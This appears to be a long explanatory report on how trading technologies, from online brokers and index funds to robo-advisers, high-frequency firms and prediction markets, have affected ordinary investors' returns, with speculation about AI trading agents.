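Options are zero-sum, so individuals find it harder to make money on them than on shares. An option gives its buyer the right to trade something at a set price until a set date. One that expires in a few days costs little and either pays off quickly or becomes worthless. Svetlana Bryzgalova, Anna Pavlova and Taisiya Sikorskaya (2023) found in *Retail Trading in Options and the Rise of the Big Three Wholesalers* that individual investors in America favor cheap options that expire within about a week, and that these investors lose money on average.

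The spread on these options averaged 12.6 percent. A person who bought $100 worth and then sold at the quoted prices would lose around $12, although brokers can sometimes get customers a better price. That is nearly three times the share of their stake that phone investors in the early 1990s paid to buy and sell a stock. The commission had disappeared, but people had moved to a product with a much wider spread.

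In *The Performance and Persistence of Individual Investors*, Bauer, Cosemans and Eichholtz studied more than 68,000 accounts and eight million trades at a Dutch online broker. The average customer lagged the market after adjustment for risk and style, even before costs, mainly because of customers who traded derivatives such as options. Those customers timed the market badly, overreacting to its recent moves, and paid a lot to trade. Customers who stayed out of derivatives roughly matched the market before costs. The study also found that some customers consistently did better than others.

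### Why easier trading did not bring better results

A rough formula brings these results together:

yearly loss from trading = share of the portfolio replaced × (cost of each switch + amount by which the new stock does worse than the old one).

Websites and apps made it cheaper and easier to switch from one stock to another, but they did little to help investors choose better stocks. Suppose a switch costs 4 percent, the new stock does 2 percent worse than the old one, and the investor replaces 70 percent of the portfolio a year. The investor loses 4.2 points a year. If trading becomes free, the loss drops to 1.4 points at the same rate of trading, but it returns to 4.2 points if the investor trades three times as much. Buying worse stocks increases the loss further, and evidence from German smartphone traders and crowds of Robinhood buyers suggests that some people did buy worse stocks.

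Lower costs do help people who don't respond by trading more. Someone who buys and holds an index fund or shares in a few large companies keeps the whole saving, but the studies of online and phone trading focus on people who trade, so they provide little evidence about these investors.

Kalda and colleagues cite work by Gargano and Rossi (2018) in which investors who paid more attention to their investments earned higher profits, so attention isn't harmful in itself either. Harm comes when the stocks people switch into do worse than the ones they leave.

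### What an agent could change

An AI agent affects all the terms in that formula. If the stocks it buys beat the ones it sells by more than the cost of switching, frequent trading turns from a loss into a gain. No earlier wave offered that, although robo-advisers, which run a diversified portfolio by preset rules, took over some decisions. An agent might also ask its user at 9 p.m. why they want a stock, which would restore some of the friction that the phone removed.

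How much judgment the agent supplies depends on the instruction. A user who types "Buy $200 of Ford stock" has already made the decision and is using the agent only as a more convenient app, so the record of online and phone trading seems a fair guide to how that user will fare. A user who asks the agent to find something to buy relies on its judgment, good or bad. Standing instructions add a new danger because they remove a limit on how much people trade. People who trade by hand have to sleep and go to work, but an agent can replace a portfolio many times over during those hours.

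Agents may also crowd into the same stocks. Quantpedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* describes a test in which a language model picked stocks while playing 100 different investors. The combined portfolio of 50 stocks returned 29.5 percent a year, against 15.3 percent for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. But a single neutral request produced 92 percent of the same stocks, and Quantpedia concludes that the model was mostly repeating which companies the media covered most. That is a form of attention-driven buying, like the rush into small companies on Robinhood. However, all 50 stocks were in the S&P 500, and crowds of Robinhood users did no detectable harm to their returns in companies that large. Agents that favor the same famous companies may therefore cost their owners less than the crowds of 2020 cost investors, unless the owners ask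 for small, exciting companies.

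## Which earlier technologies left ordinary investors better off?

The index fund probably helped ordinary investors more than any other technology, and it requires very little work from them. It holds all the shares in a list such as the S&P 500, usually in proportion to their value, so it doesn't need analysts to choose among them. Many exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose own shares trade all day on a stock exchange, are index funds.

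Fees on the average dollar invested in American funds fell from 0.80 percent a year in 2006 to 0.32 percent in 2025, according to Morningstar's *2026 US Fund Fee Study* (Evens and McCann, 2026). In 2025, index funds charged 0.10 percent on average, and active funds, whose managers choose the investments, charged 0.57 percent. If $10,000 earned 7 percent a year before fees for 20 years, it would grow to about $33,300 at the 2006 fee and $36,400 at the 2025 fee.

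Competition passed much of this saving to customers. One S&P 500 fund is much like another, so companies compete on price, and in 2018 Fidelity began offering index funds with no fee. Investors also lowered the average fee by moving their money to cheaper funds. They still pay some of the old cost separately, because many financial advisers who once earned commissions out of fund fees now bill their clients directly.

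Fund companies have looked for profit in more complicated products. Of the 1,538 funds that opened in 2025, one in five was a leveraged stock fund, which multiplies the daily moves of a share or an index. These leveraged funds charged 1.17 percent on average.

### What the average dollar earned

A fund's published return assumes that someone invests once, at the start, and leaves the money there. Suppose a fund gains 20 percent in one year and loses 10 percent in the next, for a total gain of 8 percent. An investor who put in $1,000 at the start and, encouraged by the good year, added $8,800 at the end of it would have $9,000 after investing $9,800.

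*Mind the Gap 2026* (Ptak, 2026), another Morningstar report, measures this effect across nearly 23,000 American funds. Over the ten years to the end of 2025, the funds returned 9.9 percent a year, while the average dollar invested in them earned 8.7 percent. Over ten years, $10,000 grows to about $25,700 at the first rate and $23,000 at the second.

| Kind of fund | Funds' yearly return | Average dollar's yearly return |
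|---|---|---|
| All funds | 9.9% | 8.7% |
| US stock funds | 13.3% | 12.8% |
| US stock index funds | 13.8% | 13.7% |
| US stock active funds | 12.9% | 11.8% |
| International stock index funds | 9.3% | 7.7% |
| International stock active funds | 8.7% | 7.9% |

The average dollar in a US stock index fund earned 1.9 percentage points a year more than the average dollar in an active one. About half of that gap came from the index funds' higher returns and the rest from their investors' better timing.

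Indexing alone doesn't prevent bad timing, since the gap for international stocks was wider in index funds than in active ones. ETFs also had a wider gap than traditional mutual funds, at 1.6 points against 1.2. Ptak thinks that where and how people use a fund matters more than whether it tracks an index. Someone who buys through a retirement plan adds money automatically every payday, while someone with a brokerage account has to decide when to buy and can sell at any time. Volatility makes those decisions harder. The gap was 0.4 points a year in the calmest fifth of funds and 2.1 points in the most volatile fifth.

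Cryptocurrency funds are an extreme case. They gave ordinary investors an easy way to own bitcoin, and from January 2024 to June 2026 they returned 8.5 percent a year. But the average dollar in them lost 5.8 percent a year, according to Morningstar (2026), because investors put in the most money after the price had jumped and withdrew some of it during the downturn.

Ptak warns that these gaps don't prove individuals are foolish. Someone who saves part of every paycheck can also show a gap if the fund's best years came before most of their money went in.

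### Robo-advisers

Most robo-advisers trade automatically to keep a client's portfolio on target, but some leave the final decision to the client. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, studied one of the latter, which an Indian broker introduced in July 2015. It took the stocks a client already owned, could add up to 15 others that were easy to trade, and used three years of daily prices to calculate the mix with the best Sharpe ratio. The client could then place all the necessary orders with one click.

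Clients who had owned one or two stocks roughly doubled the number they held, and their portfolios became less volatile and did better against the market. Clients who had owned more than ten stocks ended up with slightly fewer, paid more in trading fees, and did no better than before. Both groups became less prone to the common mistake of selling shares that have risen while keeping ones that have fallen, a tendency that shrank by about 30 percent on average.

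These changes might have happened without the tool if people started using it when they were already planning to reorganize their investments. D'Acunto and colleagues tested this with the broker's phone records. On certain days staff called clients to promote the tool, so the researchers compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients who didn't pick up. This comparison also showed better returns and smaller biases, but not the fall in volatility. The test is imperfect because a client who answers and agrees to try the tool may differ from one who misses the call. Since the tool relied on recent prices, it was also likely to favor stocks that had risen a lot, which may have inflated its results over such a short period.

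A German bank's robo-adviser, more conventional in design, asked clients how much risk they would accept and how long they wanted to invest, then proposed a mix of funds, listing the cheapest first. In *Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior* (2024), Loos, Ma and colleagues followed the 11,145 people who signed up between 2014 and 2017, about 40 percent of whom were already clients of the bank. After joining, these existing clients raised the share of their portfolios in risky assets by 9.5 percentage points, from about 45 percent. The share in index funds rose by 20.6 points, from about 12 percent, and they relied less on German companies.

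Most of these changes were larger for people who had managed their own money than for people who had worked with a human adviser. The index fund share rose by 21 percentage points in the self-directed group and by about 5 in the advised group. The bank had advertised the service to randomly chosen clients at different times, and the effects were at least as large among those who joined after an advertisement as among those who joined unprompted. This makes it less likely that the changes occurred because clients had already decided to invest differently.

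Loos and colleagues measured clients' holdings, not their returns. The number of trades rose from 1.7 to 3.7 a month, and they did not calculate what the extra trading cost. All of the increase came from purchases, and some of it may be regular saving, which the service encouraged.

Vanguard, an American fund company, runs a service that also does the trading. After a client discusses a plan with a human adviser, the program checks the portfolio every quarter and rebalances it if it has drifted too far. In *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, Rossi and Utkus (2020) studied more than 80,000 people who had previously managed their own investments. The share of their wealth in index funds rose from 47 to 83 percent, and the share in cash fell from 22 to 1 percent.

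Clients of Vanguard's advice service had better risk-adjusted returns throughout the data, which covered up to three years, mainly because their portfolios became less risky. People who had traded heavily or held a lot of cash gained the most. Most clients didn't save money on fees, however. Their funds' fees fell from 0.19 to 0.09 percent a year, but Vanguard charged another 0.30 percent for the advice, so the total roughly doubled. The typical client was 65 years old and had $282,000 invested. Utkus, one of the researchers, worked at Vanguard, which had an interest in the result.

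### Why people with few stocks gained most

Each additional stock reduces a portfolio's risk by less than the one before. If all stocks are equally volatile and any two of them are equally correlated, meaning that they move together to the same degree, an equally divided portfolio of n stocks has

volatility = volatility of one stock × √(correlation + (1 − correlation) ÷ n).

If each stock has a volatility of 40 percent and any two have a correlation of 0.25, an equally weighted portfolio of two stocks has a volatility of 32 percent, one of ten has 23 percent and one of twenty has 21 percent. Going from one stock to two removes 8 points of volatility, and going from ten to twenty removes less than 2. Volatility stays above 20 percent however many stocks the investor adds, because the remaining risk affects all companies at once.

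Lower volatility also helps money grow. Over many years, an investment grows at roughly its average yearly return minus half the square of its volatility. Volatility of 40 percent reduces growth by about 8 percentage points a year, and volatility of 20 percent reduces it by about 2. An investor who moves from one stock to many can therefore end up with more money even if the new stocks have the same average return as the old one.

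Diversification can benefit one investor without anyone else losing. An investor who replaces one stock with twenty does not need to outguess other traders, so the benefit survives when millions of people do the same, whereas an advantage over other traders usually does not. An investor who already holds a diversified portfolio has nothing more to gain this way. To help that person, a new tool has to find better stocks than other investors do, and the Indian optimizer apparently couldn't.

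### Free company filings

American companies must file detailed reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's financial markets. Until the 1990s they filed about 700,000 a year on paper, and the public could read them in only three libraries, in Washington, New York and Chicago (Gomez, 2020). Between 1993 and 1996 the SEC moved companies in stages to EDGAR, an online database.

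EDGAR was introduced in stages, so researchers could compare companies that were already on it with companies that were not. Gao and Huang (2018), in *Informing the Market*, found that once a company's filings were online, individuals' trades in its shares better predicted how the shares then performed. The effect was stronger for people with internet access, according to the published version (2020). This is the best evidence that free information improved individuals' choices of stocks, but the average household that Barber and Odean studied still lagged the market over 1991–96, when EDGAR was introduced.

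Professional investors may have gained more. Gomez used the same staged introduction and found that EDGAR widened the information gap between more and less sophisticated investors. According to the Fox School of Business summary, *The Effect of Mandatory Disclosure Dissemination on Information Asymmetry Among Investors*, the effect was larger for companies with long, complicated filings and those followed by few analysts. The two results are compatible, because individuals could have learned more than they knew before while experts, who could make sense of a 200-page report, learned even more. That would fit the model by Kacperczyk and colleagues, in which technology multiplies the capacity investors already have.

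In 2009 the SEC went further and required companies to file their accounts in XBRL, a format that labels each figure so that software can find it. The SEC expected this to help small investors most, because they had the fewest resources for copying figures by hand. Blankespoor, Miller and White tested this in *Initial evidence on the market impact of the XBRL mandate* by measuring the spread, the gap between the prices at which market makers buy and sell a company's shares. Market makers widen the spread when they fear trading with someone who knows more than they do. In the year after the requirement took effect, spreads around annual reports widened at companies that had adopted XBRL, and trading volume fell, particularly in small trades. These effects may have faded somewhat in later years.

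XBRL helped smaller professional investors. *Leveling the Playing Field between Large and Small Institutions* reports that after 2009, small institutions improved more than large ones in how quickly they traded on annual reports and how well they picked stocks around them. Small institutions already employed people who understood accounts but had lacked cheap data. Most individual investors lacked both the data and the understanding. A later version of the format, which the SEC adopted in 2018, made prices reflect information faster, according to the American Accounting Association's *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the iXBRL Adoption*. That leaves slow readers less time to profit from what they find.

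### Does it pay to pay attention?

If free information helps only people who use it, those who spend more time on research should do better. Gargano and Rossi (2016), in *Does it Pay to Pay Attention?*, tested this with about 11,000 accounts at an American broker between January 2013 and June 2014. The data include every page customers opened on the broker's website and how long they stayed there.

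Customers who were one standard deviation more attentive than average had Sharpe ratios about 7 percent higher. But the average customer's ratio was 1.32 in a period when the market's was 2.62, so the more attentive customers' advantage was only about a fourteenth of that gap.

People may also look at their accounts more when they are winning, so Gargano and Rossi compared each person's unusually attentive days with the same person's other days. Returns after the attentive days were about 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points a year higher, after adjusting for the types of stocks held, so past success probably doesn't explain the whole result. The comparison doesn't show that getting people to log in more often would help them, because something else, such as news about a company, could both draw their attention and move the price.

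Individual trades suggest that attention mostly prevented mistakes. When customers had paid little attention, the stocks they sold went on to beat the ones they bought by more than 3 percentage points a year. When they had paid close attention, the gap was about 1 point and could have been chance, so even careful trades left them no better off than keeping what they had. The most attentive fifth of customers gained nothing from additional attention, and among equally attentive customers, those who traded more earned less.

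### Did individuals beat the professionals in 2025?

*How ‘dumb money’ took over stock markets* (Veiga, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that individuals' picks beat two popular funds, SPY and QQQ, in 2025. These funds track the S&P 500 and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100, although the article describes them as professionally managed, so the claim is that individuals beat the market. The article does not report who did the analysis, how large the margin was, or whether individuals took more risk. It attributes its figure for individuals' trading, $5.4 trillion in 2025, up 47 percent in a year, to the research firm Vanda.

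DALBAR (2026), a firm that compares investors' returns with the market's every year, estimates that the average stock investor earned 17.16 percent in 2025, while the S&P 500 returned 17.88 percent. The gap was one of the smallest since 1985, and far smaller than the 8.48 points of 2024.

Beating professional stock pickers is much easier than beating the market. InvestmentNews' *Active managers face shrinking odds of beating indexes, Morningstar finds* (2026) reports that only 38 percent of active funds survived 2025 and did better than comparable index funds. The share rose to just over 40 percent in the year to June 2026 but was one in four over ten years, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026). DALBAR's average investor could easily have beaten most professional fund managers in 2025 while lagging the market, and so could someone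 who bought and held an index fund.

Exposure to rising technology stocks could explain an individual's lead over the S&P 500. Suppose cash paid 4 percent in 2025 and an individual's portfolio had a beta of 1.2. With the S&P 500 up 17.88 percent, the portfolio should have gained about 20.7 percent, a lead of almost 3 points that required no skill. Individuals do seem to favor such stocks. Microsoft, Netflix and Tesla were among the most popular purchases by customers of the broker Charles Schwab in January 2026. According to Ptak, funds that buy large, fast-growing companies returned 15.9 percent a year over the decade, compared with 14.0 percent for funds that buy large companies of all kinds.

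The 2025 figures don't cover the autumn 2026 sell-off in technology shares, which tested the same exposure in a falling market. After the good year, $10,000 invested in the example portfolio is worth $12,066, and $10,000 in the S&P 500 is worth $11,788. If the market then falls 10 percent, the portfolio should fall 12 percent, to $10,618, while the index investment falls to $10,609. The portfolio's lead shrinks to $9, and investors who added money near the peak do worse, as buyers of cryptocurrency funds did.

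Individual investors may have timed their purchases well over short periods. In April 2025 the S&P 500 fell more than 10 percent in two days after President Trump announced new tariffs, and Vanda estimates that individuals bought more than $5 billion of stocks during the fall. A study by David McLean, Jeffrey Pontiff and Christopher Reilly, summarized in Morningstar's *Corporations Are Winning the Stock Market*, found that between 2006 and 2017 the stocks individuals rushed to buy in a given week tended to do well afterward, but the stocks they had accumulated over one to three years tended to do badly. None of the six types of institution in the study, including hedge funds and mutual funds, could reliably pick good stocks to own. Short sellers and companies trading their own shares did best.

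### Tools that decide less, or decide for the user

Cheaper tools helped most when they cut the cost of holding a diversified portfolio or took decisions away from the user, as index funds in retirement plans and Vanguard's service did. Tools that encouraged users to make more decisions, including trading websites and phone apps, mostly did not help. Jonathan Reuter, a finance professor, grouped the evidence similarly in 2021 when he discussed the smartphone study by Kalda and colleagues, placing robo-advice on the bright side and trading apps on the dark side.

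The same product can both help and hurt investors. An ETF is cheaper than a mutual fund but easier to trade on impulse, and the Indian optimizer diversified the portfolios of people who needed it but encouraged others to trade. EDGAR is a partial exception because it improved individuals' decisions without making any for them, though people who could read company accounts probably gained more.

AI agents could leave ordinary investors better or worse off, depending on their instructions. An agent that buys index funds every month and rebalances them twice a year would do much of what Vanguard's service does, possibly for less than 0.30 percent a year, while one that proposes a new trade every morning would be more like a phone trading app.

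## Who made the money once markets were automated?

On a modern exchange, an AI agent often trades against another program. Trading firms have run such programs for decades, so there is already a record of what happens when software competes with people and with other software. Most of these programs follow fixed rules or statistical forecasts, so they are an imperfect precedent for AI agents. But the data cover millions of traders and, in some markets, show exactly which ones made money.

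### How a market maker earns money

A market maker posts standing offers to buy and sell, and someone who accepts one of these offers is a taker. Suppose a share is worth about $10.00 and a market maker offers to buy it at $9.99 and sell it at $10.01. If one taker sells a share to the market maker and another buys it, the market maker earns 2 cents and ends up with no shares. Each taker has paid about 1 cent to trade immediately.

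The market maker loses money when the price moves before it can change its offers. If news raises the share's value to $10.05, the offer to sell at $10.01 is out of date, and whoever accepts it first gains 4 cents. The market maker tries to cancel the offer before another firm accepts it. Exchanges process messages one at a time, so even if all the firms see the news at the same instant, only one can get the profit. Market makers cover these losses by widening the spread, so other takers pay for them.

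### Races measured in millionths of a second

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured how often these races happen. Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so they don't show who lost a race. The researchers obtained all the messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015 for the shares of 350 large companies, including failed attempts to trade or cancel.

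An average company among the 100 largest had 537 races a day in its shares, about one a minute. Six firms won 82 percent of the races. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth only about £2, but races accounted for 22 percent of trading volume in these shares.

The races cost other investors about half a basis point of the value of their trades, or around 50 pence on a £10,000 purchase. Few individuals would notice, but Aquilina and colleagues put the total at about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. They estimate that stopping the races would reduce what investors pay to trade immediately by 17 percent. Exchanges could end the races by collecting orders over short intervals and processing each batch together.

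Each trading firm's share of the income also depends on its speed. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, followed 16 high-frequency firms in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. The five fastest, and especially the single fastest, earned much more than the others. Earnings depended on a firm's speed rank rather than its absolute speed. When the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections in 2011 and 2012, firms that moved up the ranking earned more.

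The fastest firms made more money by reaching more opportunities before anyone else. Their earnings per krona traded were no higher. Over the five years, new firms entered and the whole industry got faster, but revenue stayed as concentrated as before. The new firms were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. In the theory of cheap information, by contrast, new entrants reduce the profit available.

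Cheap AI agents are unlikely to change this part of the market. A language model that takes one second to answer is about 100,000 times too slow for a race that ends in 10 millionths of a second, and a faster model would not help if rivals could buy it too. But only about half of the Swedish firms reacted at close to the fastest speeds. Baron and colleagues suggest that the others may use computers to interpret news or patterns in other traders' orders, which is closer to what an agent does.

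### India's derivatives traders

India has the fullest public record of how individuals fare against trading firms. Its securities regulator, SEBI, can see the results of everyone who trades derivatives (options and futures) on the country's two main stock exchanges. *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026) reports the results for SEBI up to March 2026, when FY26 ended.

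In FY26, 87.7 percent of individual traders lost money. Their combined net loss was ₹91,685 crore (roughly $10 billion; a crore is ten million). This figure covers 7.9 million people at 15 brokers, about 90 percent of all individual traders. They paid about ₹25,000 crore in brokerage, taxes and other charges, so more than a quarter of the loss went to brokers, exchanges and the government. Even before these costs, 82.1 percent lost money.

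The rest of the money went to other traders. Derivatives are zero-sum before costs, and the regulator's figures for the whole market add up almost exactly:

| Group | FY25 gross result (₹ crore) | FY26 gross result (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | −97,882 | −72,243 |
| Proprietary traders (firms trading their own money) | +45,955 | +44,483 |
| Foreign investors | +31,085 | +13,896 |
| Companies and trusts | +10,392 | +8,092 |
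| Mutual funds | +5,613 | +2,595 |
| Partnerships | +4,737 | +2,953 |
| Other domestic institutions | +101 | +225 |

Individuals lost 26 percent less in FY26 than in FY25, after SEBI restricted short-lived contracts and raised the minimum trade size, and many small traders left. Foreign investors' and mutual funds' profits fell by more than half, but the proprietary traders' profit barely fell, so their share of all gains rose from 47 to 62 percent.

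Ten firms earned ₹33,124 crore, or 74.5 percent of the proprietary traders' gross profit. They also did about 85 percent of the proprietary traders' options trading, which produced nearly all of the group's profit. They therefore seem to have earned more than smaller firms by trading more, as the biggest winners in Sweden did, and not by making more per rupee traded.

Gross profit overstates what these firms kept because it leaves out the cost of staff, data and computers. It also covers only derivatives. A foreign fund that uses options to protect its Indian shares may lose on the shares when it gains on the options.

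Most individual traders with high incomes still lost money. Among traders whose income the researchers knew, 81 percent of those earning more than ₹10 million a year lost money, compared with 88 percent of those earning less than ₹500,000. The 20 individuals who traded the most lost ₹770 million together before costs. Capital probably helps most when it pays for systems and staff, which few individuals have.

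### Did algorithms help India's individuals?

Over the two years, entities that used algorithms earned 99 percent of the gross profits of proprietary traders and foreign investors. SEBI counts anyone who placed at least one algorithmic order during the year as an algorithm user, so some of that profit may have come from non-algorithmic orders. Firms that used no algorithms earned very little, although they made up more than half of the proprietary traders in FY26.

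The same split among individual traders looks like evidence of how automation affects ordinary people. Over the two years, individuals counted as algorithm users lost ₹51,728 crore before costs, and the others lost ₹118,396 crore. Algorithm users made up about 15 percent of individual traders in FY26 but accounted for 30 percent of the two-year losses. If their share was similar in FY25, they lost on average about two and a half times as much per person as the others.

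Neither comparison is strong evidence about algorithms, because many of the people counted as using one never chose to. Indian brokers automatically close day-trading positions that customers leave open, typically after 3:20 p.m., and SEBI's data count the closing order as the customer's algorithmic trade. Someone who bought an option by hand and forgot about it is therefore in the same group as someone running a trading program.

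The definition is also more likely to include active traders. Someone who places 500 orders a year has many more chances to have a position closed automatically than someone who places five, and people who trade more tend to lose more. A fair test would identify customers whose own programs placed the orders, then compare their losses per rupee traded with those of people who traded similar amounts by hand.

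### Who wins on Polymarket

Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets whose contracts pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents implies a chance of roughly 40 percent. Polymarket's trades are on a public ledger, so researchers can calculate each account's profit, although one person may own several accounts.

*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion. The top 1 percent of profitable users took 76.5 percent of all profits. That group is about 0.3 percent of all users, because 68.8 percent of users lost money, according to BeInCrypto's report on the same study, *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*.

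Successful users mostly posted offers and waited, while unsuccessful ones accepted offers that others had posted. Unsuccessful users also traded more at extreme prices. The bottom 95 percent of users made 56 percent of their trades below 10 cents or above 90 cents, compared with 28 percent for the top 0.1 percent of earners.

A trader can pick winners and still lose money by paying too much for them. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* presents Joshua Della Vedova's study of 222 million trades. Individuals picked the right outcome 51.3 percent of the time and lost money, while automated traders were right about half the time and earned $133 million. For example, an individual who paid an average of 53 cents for $1 contracts that pay out 51.3 percent of the time would lose an average of 1.7 cents per contract. A program that paid 49 cents for contracts that pay out half the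 time would earn 1 cent. An agent that improves its user's forecasts but accepts the listed price may therefore not make the user any money.

Bloomberg journalists used Della Vedova's definition of a bot, which is an account that averages at least 50 trades on the days it is active or makes at least 1,000 trades overall. According to Silverman, Popper and Patino, in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, these accounts made $131 million between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and all the others together lost the same amount. Matching totals are expected in a zero-sum market, so the finding is that the less active accounts were on the losing side.

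Most of the profit went to 823 accounts that each made more than $100,000. Most of the bots lost money. The definition of a bot is based on activity, not automation, so it counts busy human traders as bots and misses AI agents that trade only twice a day.

### What happened to Kalshi's users

Kalshi, an American exchange, does not publish individual accounts, but it gave researchers anonymized records of its 2024 election markets. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) grouped users by how often they traded during the month before the vote. The returns below are profits after fees, divided by dollars traded.

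| Number of trades | Share of users | Share of volume | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

The first row partly reflects who won the election. In the presidential market, people who traded once put 73 percent of their money on Kamala Harris, and many of their losses would have been gains if she had won. The heaviest traders put 64 percent of theirs on Donald Trump, so some of their profit may come from his win.

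The middle rows are harder to explain that way. Users with 2 to 10 trades put 56 percent of their presidential money on Trump, who won, and those with 11 to 100 trades put 59 percent on him, yet both groups lost almost 10 percent across all the election markets. This fits Della Vedova's finding that price matters more than prediction.

The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) gives a much larger estimate. The American think tank analyzed more than 400 million trades, worth over $32 billion, from July 2021 to May 2026, and estimated that individuals lost $583.5 million, or about 1.8 percent of the money traded. Sports accounted for $371.6 million of the losses, nearly two thirds.

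The data did not show which traders were individuals, so the institute counted all takers as individuals. But professionals also accept offers when they see a good price, and some individuals post offers. The $583.5 million is therefore an estimate of what takers lost. Individuals could have lost more or less than that, depending on how much professional takers won and how the individuals who posted offers fared.

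### Why takers overpay

The market maker in the share example earned its money from the spread, but prediction markets work differently. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) examines a day of trading in one Polymarket contract, a bet on whether bitcoin will rise or fall in the next five minutes. Regular market makers made $45,300 that day, while individuals lost $66,700. The market makers earned 91.4 percent of their profit by holding contracts until the result was known.

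Holding a bet to the end makes money on average only if the price was wrong. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that the error comes from takers paying too much for YES, the side that wins if the event happens, especially when the question concerns one person or company. Market makers who sell them YES can profit without forecasting any particular event, as long as takers are too optimistic on average.

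Market makers made a profit of about 1.9 cents per contract on questions about one person or company, and 0.8 cents on broader questions, such as where a stock index will close. On the questions about one person or company, they won 63.4 percent of contracts, gaining an average of 16.34 cents on each, and lost an average of 23.13 cents on each of the others.

An agent could reduce these losses by telling its user that YES is usually overpriced, or by refusing to pay more than a set amount. It could also increase them by making it easier to bet on every match and news story. If enough takers became more careful, the market makers' profits would shrink even if no one outcompeted them.

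### Cheaper trading, luck and payment for a service

Defenders of automated markets point out that everyone pays less to trade, and Aquilina and colleagues agree that the shift from human to electronic trading has clearly cut costs overall. In their London data, the average cost of the spread was just over 0.03 percent, while American investors in the early 1990s paid about 1 percent, on top of commissions. The London shares were unusually easy to trade, so automation explains only part of the difference.

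Most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Firms have since gone from competing over thousandths of a second to millionths and billionths, and investors have probably gained much less from that. As with the earlier commission cuts, the savings help people who don't respond by trading more.

Some of the firms' income is payment for a service. Proprietary traders account for about 60 percent of turnover in Indian derivatives, and Patankar and Rath credit them with narrowing spreads and keeping prices continuously available. Without them, individuals might have found it harder to sell an option before it expired. In the London races, however, the six leading firms accepted 80 percent of the offers that traded but had posted only 42 percent of them, so they were often taking money from other traders who were providing the service.

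Luck can also concentrate profits. If 10,000 people each win $10 and one other person wins $100,000 on a single lucky bet, that person has half the total profit without any skill. Akey and colleagues found that users who did well one month were only modestly more likely to do well the next, and they warn that even this small effect may come from which accounts kept trading.

*Whether Is Not When* (2026) tries to separate skill from luck in Polymarket bets on the date of an event, such as whether something will happen by March or by June. The top 1 percent of profitable accounts took 80 percent of the profit from timing. Among 13,241 accounts that had bet on at least five such events, 7.8 percent passed a test that about 5 percent would pass by luck. An estimated 1.4 to 3.8 percent had real skill, and these accounts tended to be large.

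In another study, reported by The Jerusalem Post, researchers simulated each account's trades 10,000 times with random outcomes. Only 12 percent of the biggest winners beat their simulations, and about 60 percent of the lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events. But 44 percent of the accounts they classified as skilled were still skilled in the second set, compared with about 10 percent of mutual funds in a similar test.

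Luck therefore probably explains many of the individual fortunes on Polymarket, so a user who copies last month's biggest winner may be copying a lucky streak. But luck can't plausibly explain why takers as a group lose money across hundreds of millions of trades, or why the same kinds of firms profit in India every year.

### Could an individual's agent be the market maker?

If the money goes to those who post offers, an individual could use an agent to post them. This is more realistic on prediction markets than in London shares. Bartlett and O'Hara report Kalshi's statement that only about 5 percent of matched bids come from big institutional market makers, and that the rest come from more than 2,000 smaller ones, some of them individuals. During the period they studied, large firms such as Citadel Securities stayed away, partly because they had no way to hedge bets on events.

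Polymarket also supports many market makers. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) examines 600 of its markets and finds that offers in the median market were as spread out as if 32 market makers had split them equally. Across the whole platform, however, the top 1 percent of accounts that posted offers handled 84.1 percent of the volume, according to Qin and Yang's *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026). That top 1 percent is about 12,000 accounts, so many participants still share the business.

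Polymarket also lets winners keep trading, while traditional bookmakers often limit or ban customers who keep winning (Chepkova, 2026, *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*). This policy benefits individuals with good agents as well as the professional firms it attracts.

Posting offers is risky when another trader already knows the outcome. In February 2026, Kalshi users traded 888,006 contracts in a week on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. Members of a university fraternity had heard about the family's plans from Bezos's stepson and bet on NO, and the price of YES fell from about 70 cents to 30. A market maker who bought 1,000 YES contracts at 60 cents as the price fell and held them lost $600 when Bezos didn't attend. Earning that back takes more than 31,000 contracts at an average profit of 1.9 cents each.

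A market maker can survive such losses by taking small positions in hundreds of unrelated events. An agent could monitor them cheaply, but its owner would still need enough money to hold all the positions until they settle. The owner would also need a strategy that works, because posting offers does not guarantee a profit. In *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026), three of Akey's coauthors explain that the accounts that lost the most on Polymarket were market makers too.

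## Does AI analysis close the gap between individuals and professional investors?

Far more individuals use AI to analyze investments than to trade. They ask a chatbot about a company, then decide for themselves what to buy or sell.

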